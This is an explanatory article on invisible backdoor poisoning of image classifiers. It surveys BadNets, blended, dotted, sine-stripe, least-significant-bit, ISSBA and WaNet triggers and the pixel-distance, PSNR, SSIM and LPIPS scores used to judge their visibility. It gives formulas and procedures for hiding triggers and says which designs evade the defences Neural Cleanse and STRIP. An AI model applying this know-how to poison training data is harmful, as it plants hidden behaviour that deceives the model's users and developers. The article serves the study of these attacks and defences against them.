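# Invisible Backdoor Poisons in Training Images: Poison Ink and the Measurement of Imperceptibility

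## How a backdoor enters a training set, and when a person might see it

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier sorts ordinary photographs about as well as a clean one, but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used visible triggers, such as a sticky note on a stop sign. Other researchers soon tried to hide the trigger from people. *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), for example, concealed it along the edges of the shapes in a picture. How well a trigger has to be hidden depends on who looks at the image and what they have to compare it with.

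### How a classifier learns, and what the poison adds

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class (cat, truck, the digit 7), and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Developers collect a training set of labelled images instead of writing rules for recognising each class. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's predictions are from the labels. Afterwards, the developers check the classifier's accuracy on held-out images, which were not used in training.

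The labels are the algorithm's only source of right answers. Someone who can put images into the training set can therefore add terms to the sum that training tries to make small:

$$\sum_{\text{clean images}} L(f_\theta(x),\,y)\;+\;\sum_{\text{poisoned images}} L(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t)$$

Here f is the classifier with parameters θ, L is the loss on one image, x is an image and y is its label. T is the operation that adds the trigger, and t is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images. If the parameters make both sums small, the model classifies clean images correctly and triggered ones as t. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two sums.

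Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a small version of this on 8,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In the mildest case, they chose 400 images (5% of the set) at random from the digits other than zero, stamped a three-by-three-pixel white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed its label to "0". They then trained ordinary classifiers on the whole set.

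One of these was logistic regression, which learns a weight for every pixel and class and adds up the weighted pixel values to score each class. Gu and colleagues, who used the same digits, checked that the bottom-right corner is always dark in the unaltered pictures, so a bright corner appears in training only with the label "0". Heavier weights from those nine pixels towards "0" cut the loss on the 400 poisoned images and barely raise it on the rest, where the corner is black. Once the model is in use, the attacker presents a 7 with the white square and the model classifies it as 0, although it classifies a 7 without the square correctly.

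For comparison, Khan and Abusaqer also took the same shares of the training set and gave those images random wrong labels, with no trigger. The results for logistic regression were:

| Share of training images changed | Accuracy on clean digits, random wrong labels | Accuracy on clean digits, backdoor | Triggered digits classified as "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.05% | 90.05% | – |
| 5% | 87.65% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
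| 10% | 85.90% | 89.80% | 98.89% |
| 20% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |

Random mislabelling noticeably lowers a model's accuracy, but at 5% poisoning the backdoored model got one more of the 2,000 test digits right than the clean model did. A user who checks only accuracy on ordinary images therefore cannot notice the backdoor, but anyone who opened the poisoned files would see the square.

### The quantities that researchers report

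The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set, here 400 out of 8,000. Researchers count it in different ways. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the full training set, so a nominal 10% is one image in eleven. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, describes a more serious problem. At the same percentage, an attack's success can still depend strongly on the size of the dataset, so rates from different experiments are not comparable. An attack can also work with very few poisoned images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues needed around 50 in a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, less than 0.01%, for the attack to work more than 90% of the time.

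Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without a trigger, and the attacker wants it to match what it would have been without the poisoning. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class.

Khan and Abusaqer computed that last figure, the attack success rate, only on digits that were not already zeros. The formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, uses all test images. With ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate classifier that ignored the trigger would then score 10%, because it would correctly label the images that belong to the target class. Even with those images left out, the rate does not start at zero, because models without a backdoor also make mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that models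 trained with clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore show an effect for the trucks but not for the dogs.

Khan and Abusaqer's poison was dirty-label, meaning that the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images to the target class. In a clean-label poison, the labels still match what a person sees in the images, usually because the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class. With "0" as the target, the second sum above would contain only real zeros. The model can classify those correctly from their shape, so learning the trigger reduces the loss much less, and clean-label attacks generally need some further change to the images to compensate.

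The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines clean-label poisoning as poisoning in which the attacker has no control over the labels. This definition does not guarantee that the images look right. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reports that some attacks published as clean-label produce images that do not look both natural and correctly labelled to a person inspecting them.

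### What the attacker controls

In the weaker of the two usual settings, the attacker only supplies data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know the model's design or the rest of the training set, and they pointed out that one compromised member of a data-collection team would be enough. Zhang and colleagues assumed much the same for Poison Ink, whose attacker may poison some training images but does not know or alter the loss, the training schedule or the model's structure.

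An outsider can sometimes poison a training set as well. Some very large image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses are on expired domains. The government guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) warns that whoever buys such a domain controls the images that later users of the list will download from it. It estimates that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. Its main remedy is for the curator to attach a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to every item in the list. Checking the hash reveals whether an image has changed since the curator listed it, but not whether it already contained a trigger.

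"Data only" describes the attacker's part in training. The attacker must still supply an input containing the trigger later, which is why NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

In the stronger setting, the attacker runs the whole training. Gu and colleagues described a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and hands the job to an outside firm. The user specifies the network's structure and gets back the trained parameters. A malicious trainer can add poisoned images, change settings such as the learning rate, or set parameters by hand. The user's only safeguard is to test the model on a private set of held-out images and accept it if its accuracy reaches the agreed level. A backdoored model can easily pass this test, as in the digit example.

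Only an attacker who hands data to somebody else has to worry about what that person will see in it. If the attacker runs the training and adds the poison there, the victim never sees the poisoned images, so the trigger can be any size or colour. *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), describes another advantage of controlling training, which is that the attacker can learn the trigger and the model's parameters together, fitting each to the other. Attacks that need only data also work when the attacker controls training, as the survey *Backdoor Learning* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) notes, but attacks that depend on this control don't work when the attacker can only supply data.

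*BackdoorBench* is inconsistent about which setting Poison Ink belongs to. Its text lists the method among attacks that only manipulate data, but its summary table marks it as involving control over training. The text matches what Zhang and colleagues assumed. They train a neural network to hide the trigger, but that network is the attacker's tool and is separate from the victim's classifier.

### Three occasions for looking

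A curator who reviews a training set sees each image and its label but not the original image, so even a large change may go unnoticed if the result looks like an ordinary photograph. The label can still reveal the poison, however small the change to the pixels. Li and colleagues note that in most of the invisible attacks they survey, the trigger cannot be seen but the images look mislabelled. If a photograph of a dog has a perfectly hidden trigger and the label "cat", the curator can still see that the label is wrong. How obvious the error is must depend on the task. Chen and colleagues' face dataset had 1,283 different people in it, and few reviewers would recognise them all. Calling a poisoned image invisible to a curator therefore means that the picture and its label would pass review together.

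In the simplest experiment, a participant gets a clean image and its poisoned copy and tries to tell them apart. "Invisible" then means that the participant can't see any difference between the two. As far as the pixels go, this is the hardest test a trigger can face, because the participant, unlike a curator, knows there is something to find and has the original for comparison. But the test doesn't involve the label, so a trigger can pass it and a curator can still catch the poisoned image by its label.

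Some human tests don't use direct comparison. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which 20 people, briefed on what triggers typically look like, looked at groups of five images, four clean and one poisoned. They picked the wrong image about 80% of the time, the same rate as random guessing. A group may not include the original of the poisoned image, and without it the participants are closer to the curator's position, except that they don't see the labels.

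Formal definitions of imperceptibility tend to rely on comparing a poisoned image with its original. Li and colleagues define a "perceivable risk", the chance that a person or a machine can detect a poisoned image as malicious. In one line of attacks they describe, this risk becomes a limit on the distance between the two images. An attacker has both images and can easily compute that distance, but a curator has only the poisoned one.

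The operator sees an input while the model is in use. The operator might be a guard at a door with a face-recognition camera or a moderator reviewing uploads, and has neither the original image nor a training label, and perhaps only a few seconds to look. Here, "invisible" means that the operator notices nothing suspicious in passing. Zhang and colleagues state a similar aim for Poison Ink, which is to escape human inspection at the inference stage, when the trained model is in use. However, they require each image to be visually indistinguishable from its trigger-free version, which is the participant's standard. Meeting that standard would be enough, since an image that nobody can tell from its original looks just as ordinary, but it is stricter than necessary to escape notice at a glance.

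There may be no operator to see the triggered image. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker makes the image and sends it to the model as a query, which doesn't require a person to look at it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same difficulty with a related kind of attack, in which someone alters an input to fool a model that was trained without tampering. One of their examples was a sound clip that seems harmless but makes a home voice assistant unlock a security system. To give the attacker a reason for stealth, they had to assume that a person was in the room listening and that the device did not confirm the command out loud.

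### Invisible and inconspicuous

Gilmer and colleagues also drew a distinction that applies to backdoors. An indistinguishable change is one that a person cannot detect even when comparing the result with the original. A non-suspicious input only has to look like a real input, and may differ from any earlier version as much as the attacker likes. In plainer words, a trigger is invisible if people cannot see any change, and inconspicuous if they can see it but think nothing of it.

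Chen and colleagues used a trigger that was meant to be invisible to a curator checking the training images but was in plain view of a guard when the attack was carried out. The trigger was a pair of purple sunglasses. They blended the glasses into the training images at 20% strength and judged from a few examples that the pattern was hard to make out, which is weaker evidence than a test with viewers. To attack the finished system, they raised the strength to 100%, which amounts to a person standing in front of the camera in ordinary sunglasses. With 57 poisoned images, the attack success rate was above 90%.

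For the guard, comparison with an original hardly makes sense. Gilmer and colleagues say of disguises in general that the undisguised face matters as a starting point only if the defender saw it before the disguise went on. The guard's concern is whether sunglasses seem odd on that person in that place, which could well differ between a beach and an office corridor in winter. A measure of pixel change would not show whether the guard would mind. It would only register a large alteration, since the glasses cover a good part of the face.

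## From visible patches to hidden triggers, 2017–2021

The earliest backdoor triggers were easy to see, at least during the attack itself. Over the next four years, researchers made them much fainter and then began varying the pattern from image to image. Most of these changes fixed a fault in an earlier design, but most also had a drawback for the attacker, such as a lower success rate or the need to control training.

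### Patches and overlays

BadNets used about the simplest operation possible, which is to paste over part of the image:

$$T(x)_{ij}=\begin{cases}k_{ij} & \text{inside the patch}\\ x_{ij} & \text{everywhere else}\end{cases}$$

Here xᵢⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j, and k is the picture on the patch. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues tried a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom-right corner. On photographs of US traffic signs, they tried a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each scaled to look like a sticky note on the sign.

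A one-pixel trigger was enough for the digit models. A separate model was trained for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another, and even the worst missed only 0.09% of the triggered images. Some models learned the trigger only after the training settings were adjusted, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do. In the traffic sign tests, the models read 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower.

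Chen and colleagues faded a pattern into the whole image instead of pasting it on:

$$T(x)=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

α is the blend ratio. At α = 0.2, a pixel with brightness 200 blended with a pattern pixel of 50 becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. The change is always α(k − x), so on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), no pixel can change by more than 51 at a ratio of 0.2, or about 5 at 0.02.

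They tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random pixels, and found that the random one could be much stronger before it became noticeable. At a ratio of 0.2, they could clearly see the cartoon as a watermark but found the random pattern hard to notice. They judged this themselves from example images and did not test it on viewers.

The success rates depend heavily on how strongly the attacker blends the pattern later, when using the finished model:

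| Pattern | Ratio in training | Poisoned images | Ratio in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 0.1 | 37.26% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 0.2 | 83.00% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 0.1 | 92.96% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 0.2 | 53.74% |
| Random | 0.2 | 115 | 0.5 | 97.43% |
| Random | 0.2 | 1,154 | 0.2 | 93.15% |

The paper's headline result for the random pattern, over 97% with 115 poisoned images, depends on a ratio of 0.5 in use. At that ratio, half of what the model receives is noise, so the trigger is easy to see. If the trigger has to stay as faint in use as it was in training, the attacker needs about ten times as many poisoned images to pass 90%. As with the sunglasses, the overlay is better hidden in the training images than in the images used for the attack.

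Training with a fainter trigger had one advantage. With 1,154 poisoned images and a ratio of 0.1 during the attack, models trained on the random pattern at 0.1 reached a success rate of 44.90%, against 14.17% for models trained on it at 0.2. A model that learns from a weak trigger seems to respond better to a weak trigger, although both rates are low for an attack.

### Fainter patterns and honest labels

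A blended cartoon is still a picture of something. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, replaced it with a grid of faint dots. The 2020 version of the work puts Zhong first, so later papers usually credit the attack to Zhong and colleagues. The attacker divides the image into square blocks, r pixels on each side, picks one position within the block, and adds a constant c to the pixel at that position in every block:

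$$T(x)=x+v,\qquad v_{ij}=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } (i+i_p)\bmod r=0 \text{ and } (j+j_p)\bmod r=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The numbers with the subscript p set the position within the block. One of the masks uses two-by-two blocks and c = 10, so it brightens a quarter of the pixels by 10 steps. The brightened pixels all change by the same amount, except those already near white, which can't go above 255. A blended pattern changes some pixels far more than others.

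The smaller change made the trigger harder to learn. Liao and colleagues tested it on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. When they added the poison before training, they poisoned between 1.7% and 4.7% of the training set. The best average success rate was 88.22%, and in some settings the attack failed altogether. They said stealth was difficult to quantify, and judged from sample images that people would probably not see the dots.

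They got better results by computing the mask than by laying out a grid. Their algorithm goes through the images of one class, using a stand-in for the victim's model. If the stand-in doesn't classify an image plus the current mask as the target class, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would make it do so, adds that change to the mask, and trims the mask so that no pixel changes by more than 10 steps. With 6,000 poisoned images, or 2.8% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when the attacker knew neither the victim's model nor its training data. The mask is called "adaptive", but it is the same for every image the attacker adds it to.

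All of these attacks were dirty-label. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, made their attack clean-label by adding the trigger only to images of the target class. For traffic signs, they used a set of stripes that follow a sine wave, and later papers call the attack SIG:

$$v_{ij}=\Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

Here m is the number of columns in the image, f is the number of waves that fit across it, and Δ is the strength. The value depends only on the column, so the image gains vertical light and dark bands. With Δ = 20 and f = 6, the brightness rises and falls six times from left to right, by up to 20 steps. Barni and colleagues described the result as almost, but not perfectly, invisible.

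With a clean-label trigger, the attacker can poison too many images as well as too few. If only a few target images carry the striped trigger, the network doesn't learn it. If nearly all of them do, the network may come to rely on the stripes and fail to recognise the target sign without them. The chosen share was 20% of the target class, roughly 200 of 16,000 training images, and increasing it further did not help much.

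To get high success rates, they had to make the stripes stronger at test time than in training. Across four target signs, success ranged from 26% to 73% at the weakest strength tested and from 78% to 93% at the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's success because they are averages over only the seven classes, out of 15, that were easiest to attack.

On handwritten digits, they used a ramp that brightens the image from left to right. With 30% of the target class poisoned and a ramp of at most 30 brightness steps in both training and use, the attack succeeded between 49% and 73% of the time for four target digits. A ramp of up to 80 steps in use raised this to between 87% and 92%. The network had trouble detecting the ramp in traffic sign images, where texture can hide a weak trigger from the model as well as from people, so they rejected it for those images.

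Refool (Liu and colleagues, 2020) disguised the trigger as a reflection, the faint second image that a window adds to a photograph taken through it. Abbasi and colleagues describe reflections as natural triggers that hide the backdoor in an effect found in real pictures. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lists Refool and SIG among the attacks that leave the labels unchanged. A reflection can be visible but inconspicuous, though this depends on the scene, because a reflection is more plausible in a photograph taken through a windscreen than in a scanned digit.

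### Writing in the last bit

Steganography, or hiding information in an ordinary-looking carrier such as a photograph, allowed a much smaller change. A computer normally stores each colour value as eight binary digits, or bits, and changing the last one, the least significant bit, alters the brightness by a single step. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) hid a text in these last bits.

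The attacker turns each character of the text into eight bits, goes through the colour values of the image in order, and replaces the last bit of each with the next bit of the text. The letter "A", for instance, is 01000001. Its first three bits fit into the red, green and blue values of one pixel:

| Colour value | In binary | Bit to hide | Result in binary | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 201 | 11001001 | 0 | 11001000 | 200 |
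| Green, 138 | 10001010 | 1 | 10001011 | 139 |
| Blue, 76 | 01001100 | 0 | 01001100 | 76 |

The blue value stays the same because it already ended in 0. In a typical image this happens about half the time.

In the main experiments the text was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, or 4,000 bits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 colour values. The procedure therefore writes one bit into the last bit of each value, then returns to the start of the image and writes the remaining 928 into the second-last bits. Even where both bits change, a colour value moves by no more than 3 steps.

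A network can still learn this trigger because the last bits, which look close to random in an ordinary photograph, contain the same sequence in every poisoned image. A longer text is easier to learn but alters the image slightly more. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network needed 300 passes through the training data to learn a 200-character text and 11 to learn a 600-character text.

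In each experiment, Li and colleagues (not the group behind the survey *Backdoor Learning*) made the model classify triggered images from one class as another. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 96.6% after they poisoned 4% of the source class, or 0.4% of the whole training set. On GTSRB, they needed to poison 22% of the source class to reach 95.11%. Results on handwritten digits varied more, and in the worst case the model classified only 68.22% of the triggered 2s as 6s.

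They also ran a control on the traffic signs, giving images the wrong label without hiding any text in them. Success then stayed at about 2% or less, compared with 93% to 99% with the hidden text. The models had therefore learned the hidden bits and were not just repeating the wrong labels.

These results assume an attacker who retrains a finished model, as a dishonest training service could. They don't show that someone who only supplied the images would do as well, particularly with a short text that the model needs hundreds of training passes to learn.

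The same paper describes another way to make a small trigger, which is to start from random noise and adjust it to excite a neuron that contributes strongly to the target class, while keeping the noise as small as possible. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every noise level tested under one measure of size. But the attacker still adds the same noise to every image.

### Why a fixed pattern was a weakness

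In all the attacks so far, the attacker chooses a pattern in advance and applies it to every targeted image, whatever the image shows. A pattern that disappears into grass or brickwork can stand out against a clear sky. With blending, the size of the change also depends on the brightness of the background. A white pattern blended at a ratio of 0.1 changes a pixel of value x by 0.1 × (255 − x), which is about 25 steps for a black pixel and 2 or 3 for a pale one.

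Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, blended a white square into photographs at 10%. By both of their numerical measures, the square changed the images less than the other triggers they compared, but they could still see it easily, especially against a dark background.

A faint pattern also tends to depend on exact pixel positions. Suppose someone halves the width and height of an image by averaging each two-by-two block into one pixel. The dotted mask with c = 10 brightens one pixel in each block, so the smaller image becomes 2.5 steps brighter all over and the grid disappears. Averaging also destroys hidden text. Two neighbouring values of 139 and 200 average to 169.5, and the last bit of the rounded result no longer carries either of the original bits.

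Rotation causes similar trouble, since it slants the vertical stripes of SIG and moves a patch out of its corner. A bold patch can still work if the model has learned it in many positions. In the BadNets experiments, the signs and the stickers on them appeared at various sizes and angles. A pattern that differs from its surroundings by only a few steps in pixel value probably tolerates such changes less well.

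The most damaging problem was that defenders could work out the pattern from the model alone. For each class, a defence called Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign any clean image to that class. In a clean model the patch has to be fairly large, because it must override whatever the image shows. In a backdoored model the trigger is a shortcut to the target class, so the search finds an unusually small patch for that class. When Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models with a BadNets or blended trigger, the recovered patterns resembled the white square they had used and appeared in the same corner.

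Another defence, STRIP, tests a suspicious input by laying various other pictures over it and checking whether the model's answer changes. The answer varies a lot for an ordinary photograph, but if the input contains a fixed trigger, the model keeps answering with the target class. According to the same paper, all the main defences of the time relied in some way on the trigger being the same in every image.

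### Faint noise that fits the image

The obvious fix was to compute a new trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran had already published such an attack in 2020. It uses a neural network to generate a pattern for each input, but the attacker must control the loss that the victim's model minimises. Li and colleagues' attack, which later work calls ISSBA (invisible sample-specific backdoor attack), needs only poisoned images.

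It uses a pair of networks that the attacker trains together. The encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name or number of the target class, and returns a nearly identical image with the string spread through it as faint noise. The decoder takes that image and tries to recover the string. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$2.0\,L_{\text{pixel}}+1.5\,L_{\text{LPIPS}}+0.5\,L_{\text{critic}}+1.5\,L_{\text{string}}$$

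The first term measures how much the pixel values have changed. LPIPS approximates the difference people would notice by comparing the two images' features in a neural network, and the critic is another network that helps limit visible distortion. The last term measures the decoder's mistakes. Without it, the encoder could return the original image unchanged. The encoder takes the image as input, so it produces different noise for a street than for a face, even when the string is the same.

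To make the poison, the attacker uses the encoder to embed one string in some of the training images and changes those images' labels to the target class. The attacker no longer needs the decoder. The victim trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned data, and it learns to associate traces of the string with the target class. The attacker can then trigger the backdoor with any new image by running it through the encoder. Training the encoder takes several hours, after which encoding takes about 0.2 seconds per image.

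The experiments used 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a set of photographs of 100 celebrities. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | ImageNet photographs | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.7% | 100% |
| Blended square | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| ISSBA | 99.5% | 100% |

ISSBA's attack success rate stayed above 95% on both datasets with only 2% of the images poisoned, and with 10% poisoned, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Neural Cleanse recovered only a meaningless pattern from the backdoored models. As before, the claim that the poisoned images look natural is based on the researchers' own inspection.

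They also tested whether the triggers were as specific as the name suggests, by adding the noise that the encoder had computed for one test image to a different one. On ImageNet the success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, so the noise mostly had to match its image. On faces it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, so the patterns were nearly interchangeable even though each face had its own. They suggest that faces are so alike that the classifier learned a more general version of the trigger.

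Other results also point to a common trait. Images of random noise triggered the backdoor 99.9% to 100% of the time after passing through the encoder, and an encoder trained on faces worked almost perfectly on ImageNet. The classifier may be learning, at least in part, to recognise the encoder's output in general. If so, defenders could look for this shared trait, even though the pixel changes differ between images.

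### Bending the image

WaNet, the attack that Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, moves an image's existing pixels by tiny amounts instead of adding a pattern, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched unevenly. They argued that viewers notice earlier triggers because noise, stripes and reflections are foreign to the image, and that people are much worse at spotting a slight change of shape.

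The attacker first lays a coarse k by k grid of control points over the image and gives each point a random horizontal and vertical shift between −1 and 1. The attacker then rescales the shifts so that their average size equals a chosen strength s. The main experiments used k = 4 and s = 0.5, so 16 points define the whole distortion. If the shifts are in pixels, as the paper's description implies, their average size is half a pixel in each direction.

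Every pixel needs a shift, not just the 16 control points. The next step is interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the known shifts and reads off the values in between. Finally, clipping limits any shift that would reach beyond the edge of the image, because it would otherwise leave a suspicious blank border. The complete warping field M is:

$$M=\text{clip}\!\left(\text{interpolate}\!\left(s\cdot\frac{R}{\text{mean}\,|R|}\right)\right)$$

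where R stands for the random shifts at the control points. To warp an image, the program gives each pixel the colour found at the shifted position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the nearest ones.

This changes detailed areas more than smooth ones. A point halfway between two sky pixels of brightness 100 still gets a value of 100, but a point halfway between a pixel of 100 and one of 200, at the edge of a roof, gets 150. The changes occur mostly along edges and in fine detail, which is the reverse of what happens with stripes or dots on a plain background.

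WaNet's trigger is only partly image-specific. The attacker applies the same warping field to every image, as BadNets applies the same patch, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image's content.

Nguyen and Tran judged the distortion almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75, and viewers in their own test found it harder to spot than the earlier triggers. But when they lowered k or s too far, the attack success rate dropped, because the warped images became so similar to the originals that the model treated them as ordinary mislabelled pictures.

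Models trained only on clean and warped images reached high success rates, but Neural Cleanse detected them and recovered a pattern of a few scattered dots. The models had learned small pixel-level side effects of the warping instead of the warp itself.

The solution was to add a "noise mode" to the training. Each training image x with label y now goes through one of three treatments, chosen at random:

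$$(x,y)\;\rightarrow\;\begin{cases}(x,\;y) & \text{70\% of the time}\\ (W(x,M),\;t) & \text{10\% of the time}\\ (W(x,M+\text{random shifts}),\;y) & \text{20\% of the time}\end{cases}$$

Here W is the warping operation and t is the target class. In the last case, the model is trained to classify an image correctly despite the wrong distortion. Side effects common to all warping then no longer reliably indicate the target class, so the model has to learn the particular field M. Models trained with this mode passed Neural Cleanse.

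The results for the finished models were:

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Accuracy on images with other distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% |
| CelebA faces | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% |

The last column shows that the backdoor responds to one warping field, not to warping in general. The choice of field mattered little. On CIFAR-10, eight models, each with a different random field, averaged 99.40%. The trigger still worked when the researchers photographed the images off a screen.

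The noise mode is part of training, which Nguyen and Tran assumed the attacker fully controls before handing the finished model to the victim. An attacker who could only supply images might try to imitate the noise mode by adding distorted pictures with correct labels, but at the paper's proportions that would mean altering 30% of the training set instead of 10%.

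## Scores for how much an image has changed

Researchers mostly judged by eye whether early triggers were hidden. To compare attacks in numbers, later papers borrowed scores from image processing, where engineers use them to check how much compression or resizing damages a picture. All of these scores measure how close the poisoned image is to its original, but they are a much weaker guide to whether a person can see the difference.

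### Distances between pixel values

The simplest scores start from the list of changes. If an image has n colour values (three per pixel) and the i-th one changes by dᵢ, then:

$$L_1=\sum_i |d_i|\qquad L_2=\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}\qquad L_\infty=\max_i |d_i|\qquad \text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2$$

L1 is the sum of the absolute changes in an image's values. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so large changes have more weight. L-infinity is the largest absolute change. The mean squared error (MSE) is L2 squared, divided by the number of values. All four are 0 for identical images. On the 0 to 255 scale, L-infinity can't exceed 255 and the MSE can't exceed 65,025, but L1 and L2 have no fixed maximum because larger images have more values to sum.

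The choice of distance can change which of two triggers counts as the smaller change to an image. For example, in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, one trigger could be a three-by-three patch that changes each of its 27 values by 200, while another could change every value in the image by 2.

| | Small bright patch | Faint change everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5,400 | 6,144 |
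| L2 | 1,039 | 111 |
| L-infinity | 200 | 2 |
| MSE | 352 | 4 |

By L1, the patch is the smaller change, even though it is easier to notice. The same thing happens with real attacks. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks, with pixel values scaled so that white is 1. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch had the lowest L1, at 13.2, compared with 46.5 for WaNet's warp and 230 for a blended pattern. But the patch's L-infinity was 0.811, more than four times that of either of the other two attacks.

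None of these formulas uses a pixel's position or its surroundings. If you shuffled the pixels of both images in the same way, every distance would stay the same. The distances can therefore understate or overstate how visible a change is. Blurring a photograph is obvious to a viewer but produces a small L2 distance. Sliding the whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes almost every value along an edge, and WaNet's warp is a similar kind of change.

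### PSNR

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is the MSE on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

The unit is the decibel (dB). Higher values mean smaller changes, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. Since PSNR contains nothing but the MSE, it has the same blind spots. It is easier to interpret after converting it back into brightness levels:

$$\text{typical error}=\frac{255}{10^{\,\text{PSNR}/20}}$$

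The typical error here is the square root of the MSE, a kind of average that gives large changes more weight. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet photographs, the BadNets patch scored 27.03 dB, which means a typical error of 255 / 22.5, or about 11 levels out of 255. Poison Ink scored 41.62 dB, which means 255 / 120.5, or about 2 levels.

The highest score in the comparison, 51.14 dB, belongs to text hidden in the least significant bits, and simple arithmetic reproduces it. Hiding a bit in every value leaves about half of them as they were and changes the rest by exactly 1. The MSE is therefore 0.5, and

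$$10\log_{10}\frac{65{,}025}{0.5}=51.14\text{ dB}$$

The match also shows how much text was in the pictures. To get a PSNR of 51.14 dB, Zhang and colleagues must have written to the last bit of nearly every colour value. The 4,000-bit text from the original attack would be written to fewer than 3% of the 150,528 values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and the PSNR would be about 67 dB.

### SSIM

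The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows instead of single pixels. For a window in the original and the window at the same place in the altered image, the usual formula is:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2ab+C_1}{a^2+b^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2v+C_2}{s^2+t^2+C_2}$$

Here a and b are the average brightnesses of the two windows, s² and t² are their variances (how much the brightness varies within each), and v is the covariance, which measures whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants, normally about 6.5 and 58.5, prevent division by something close to zero. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares contrast and structure. The score for the image is the average over all windows. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the images are identical.

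SSIM is largely insensitive to an even change in brightness. Adding 10 levels to every pixel doesn't change the variances or the covariance, so only the first fraction falls. In a window with an average brightness of 128, it falls to 0.997, even though the PSNR is a poor 28.1 dB. In a very dark window, with an average brightness of 10, it falls to 0.80. SSIM is more sensitive to movement, because it compares windows at fixed positions and a shifted edge no longer lines up.

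### LPIPS

LPIPS, the learned perceptual image patch similarity, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (a different Zhang from the one behind Poison Ink). To compute it, you run both images through a network that someone has already trained to classify photographs, and record the network's internal features at several layers. At each position in a layer, the features form a list of numbers. You scale each list to length 1, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply by a set of weights, and square and add the results:

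$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

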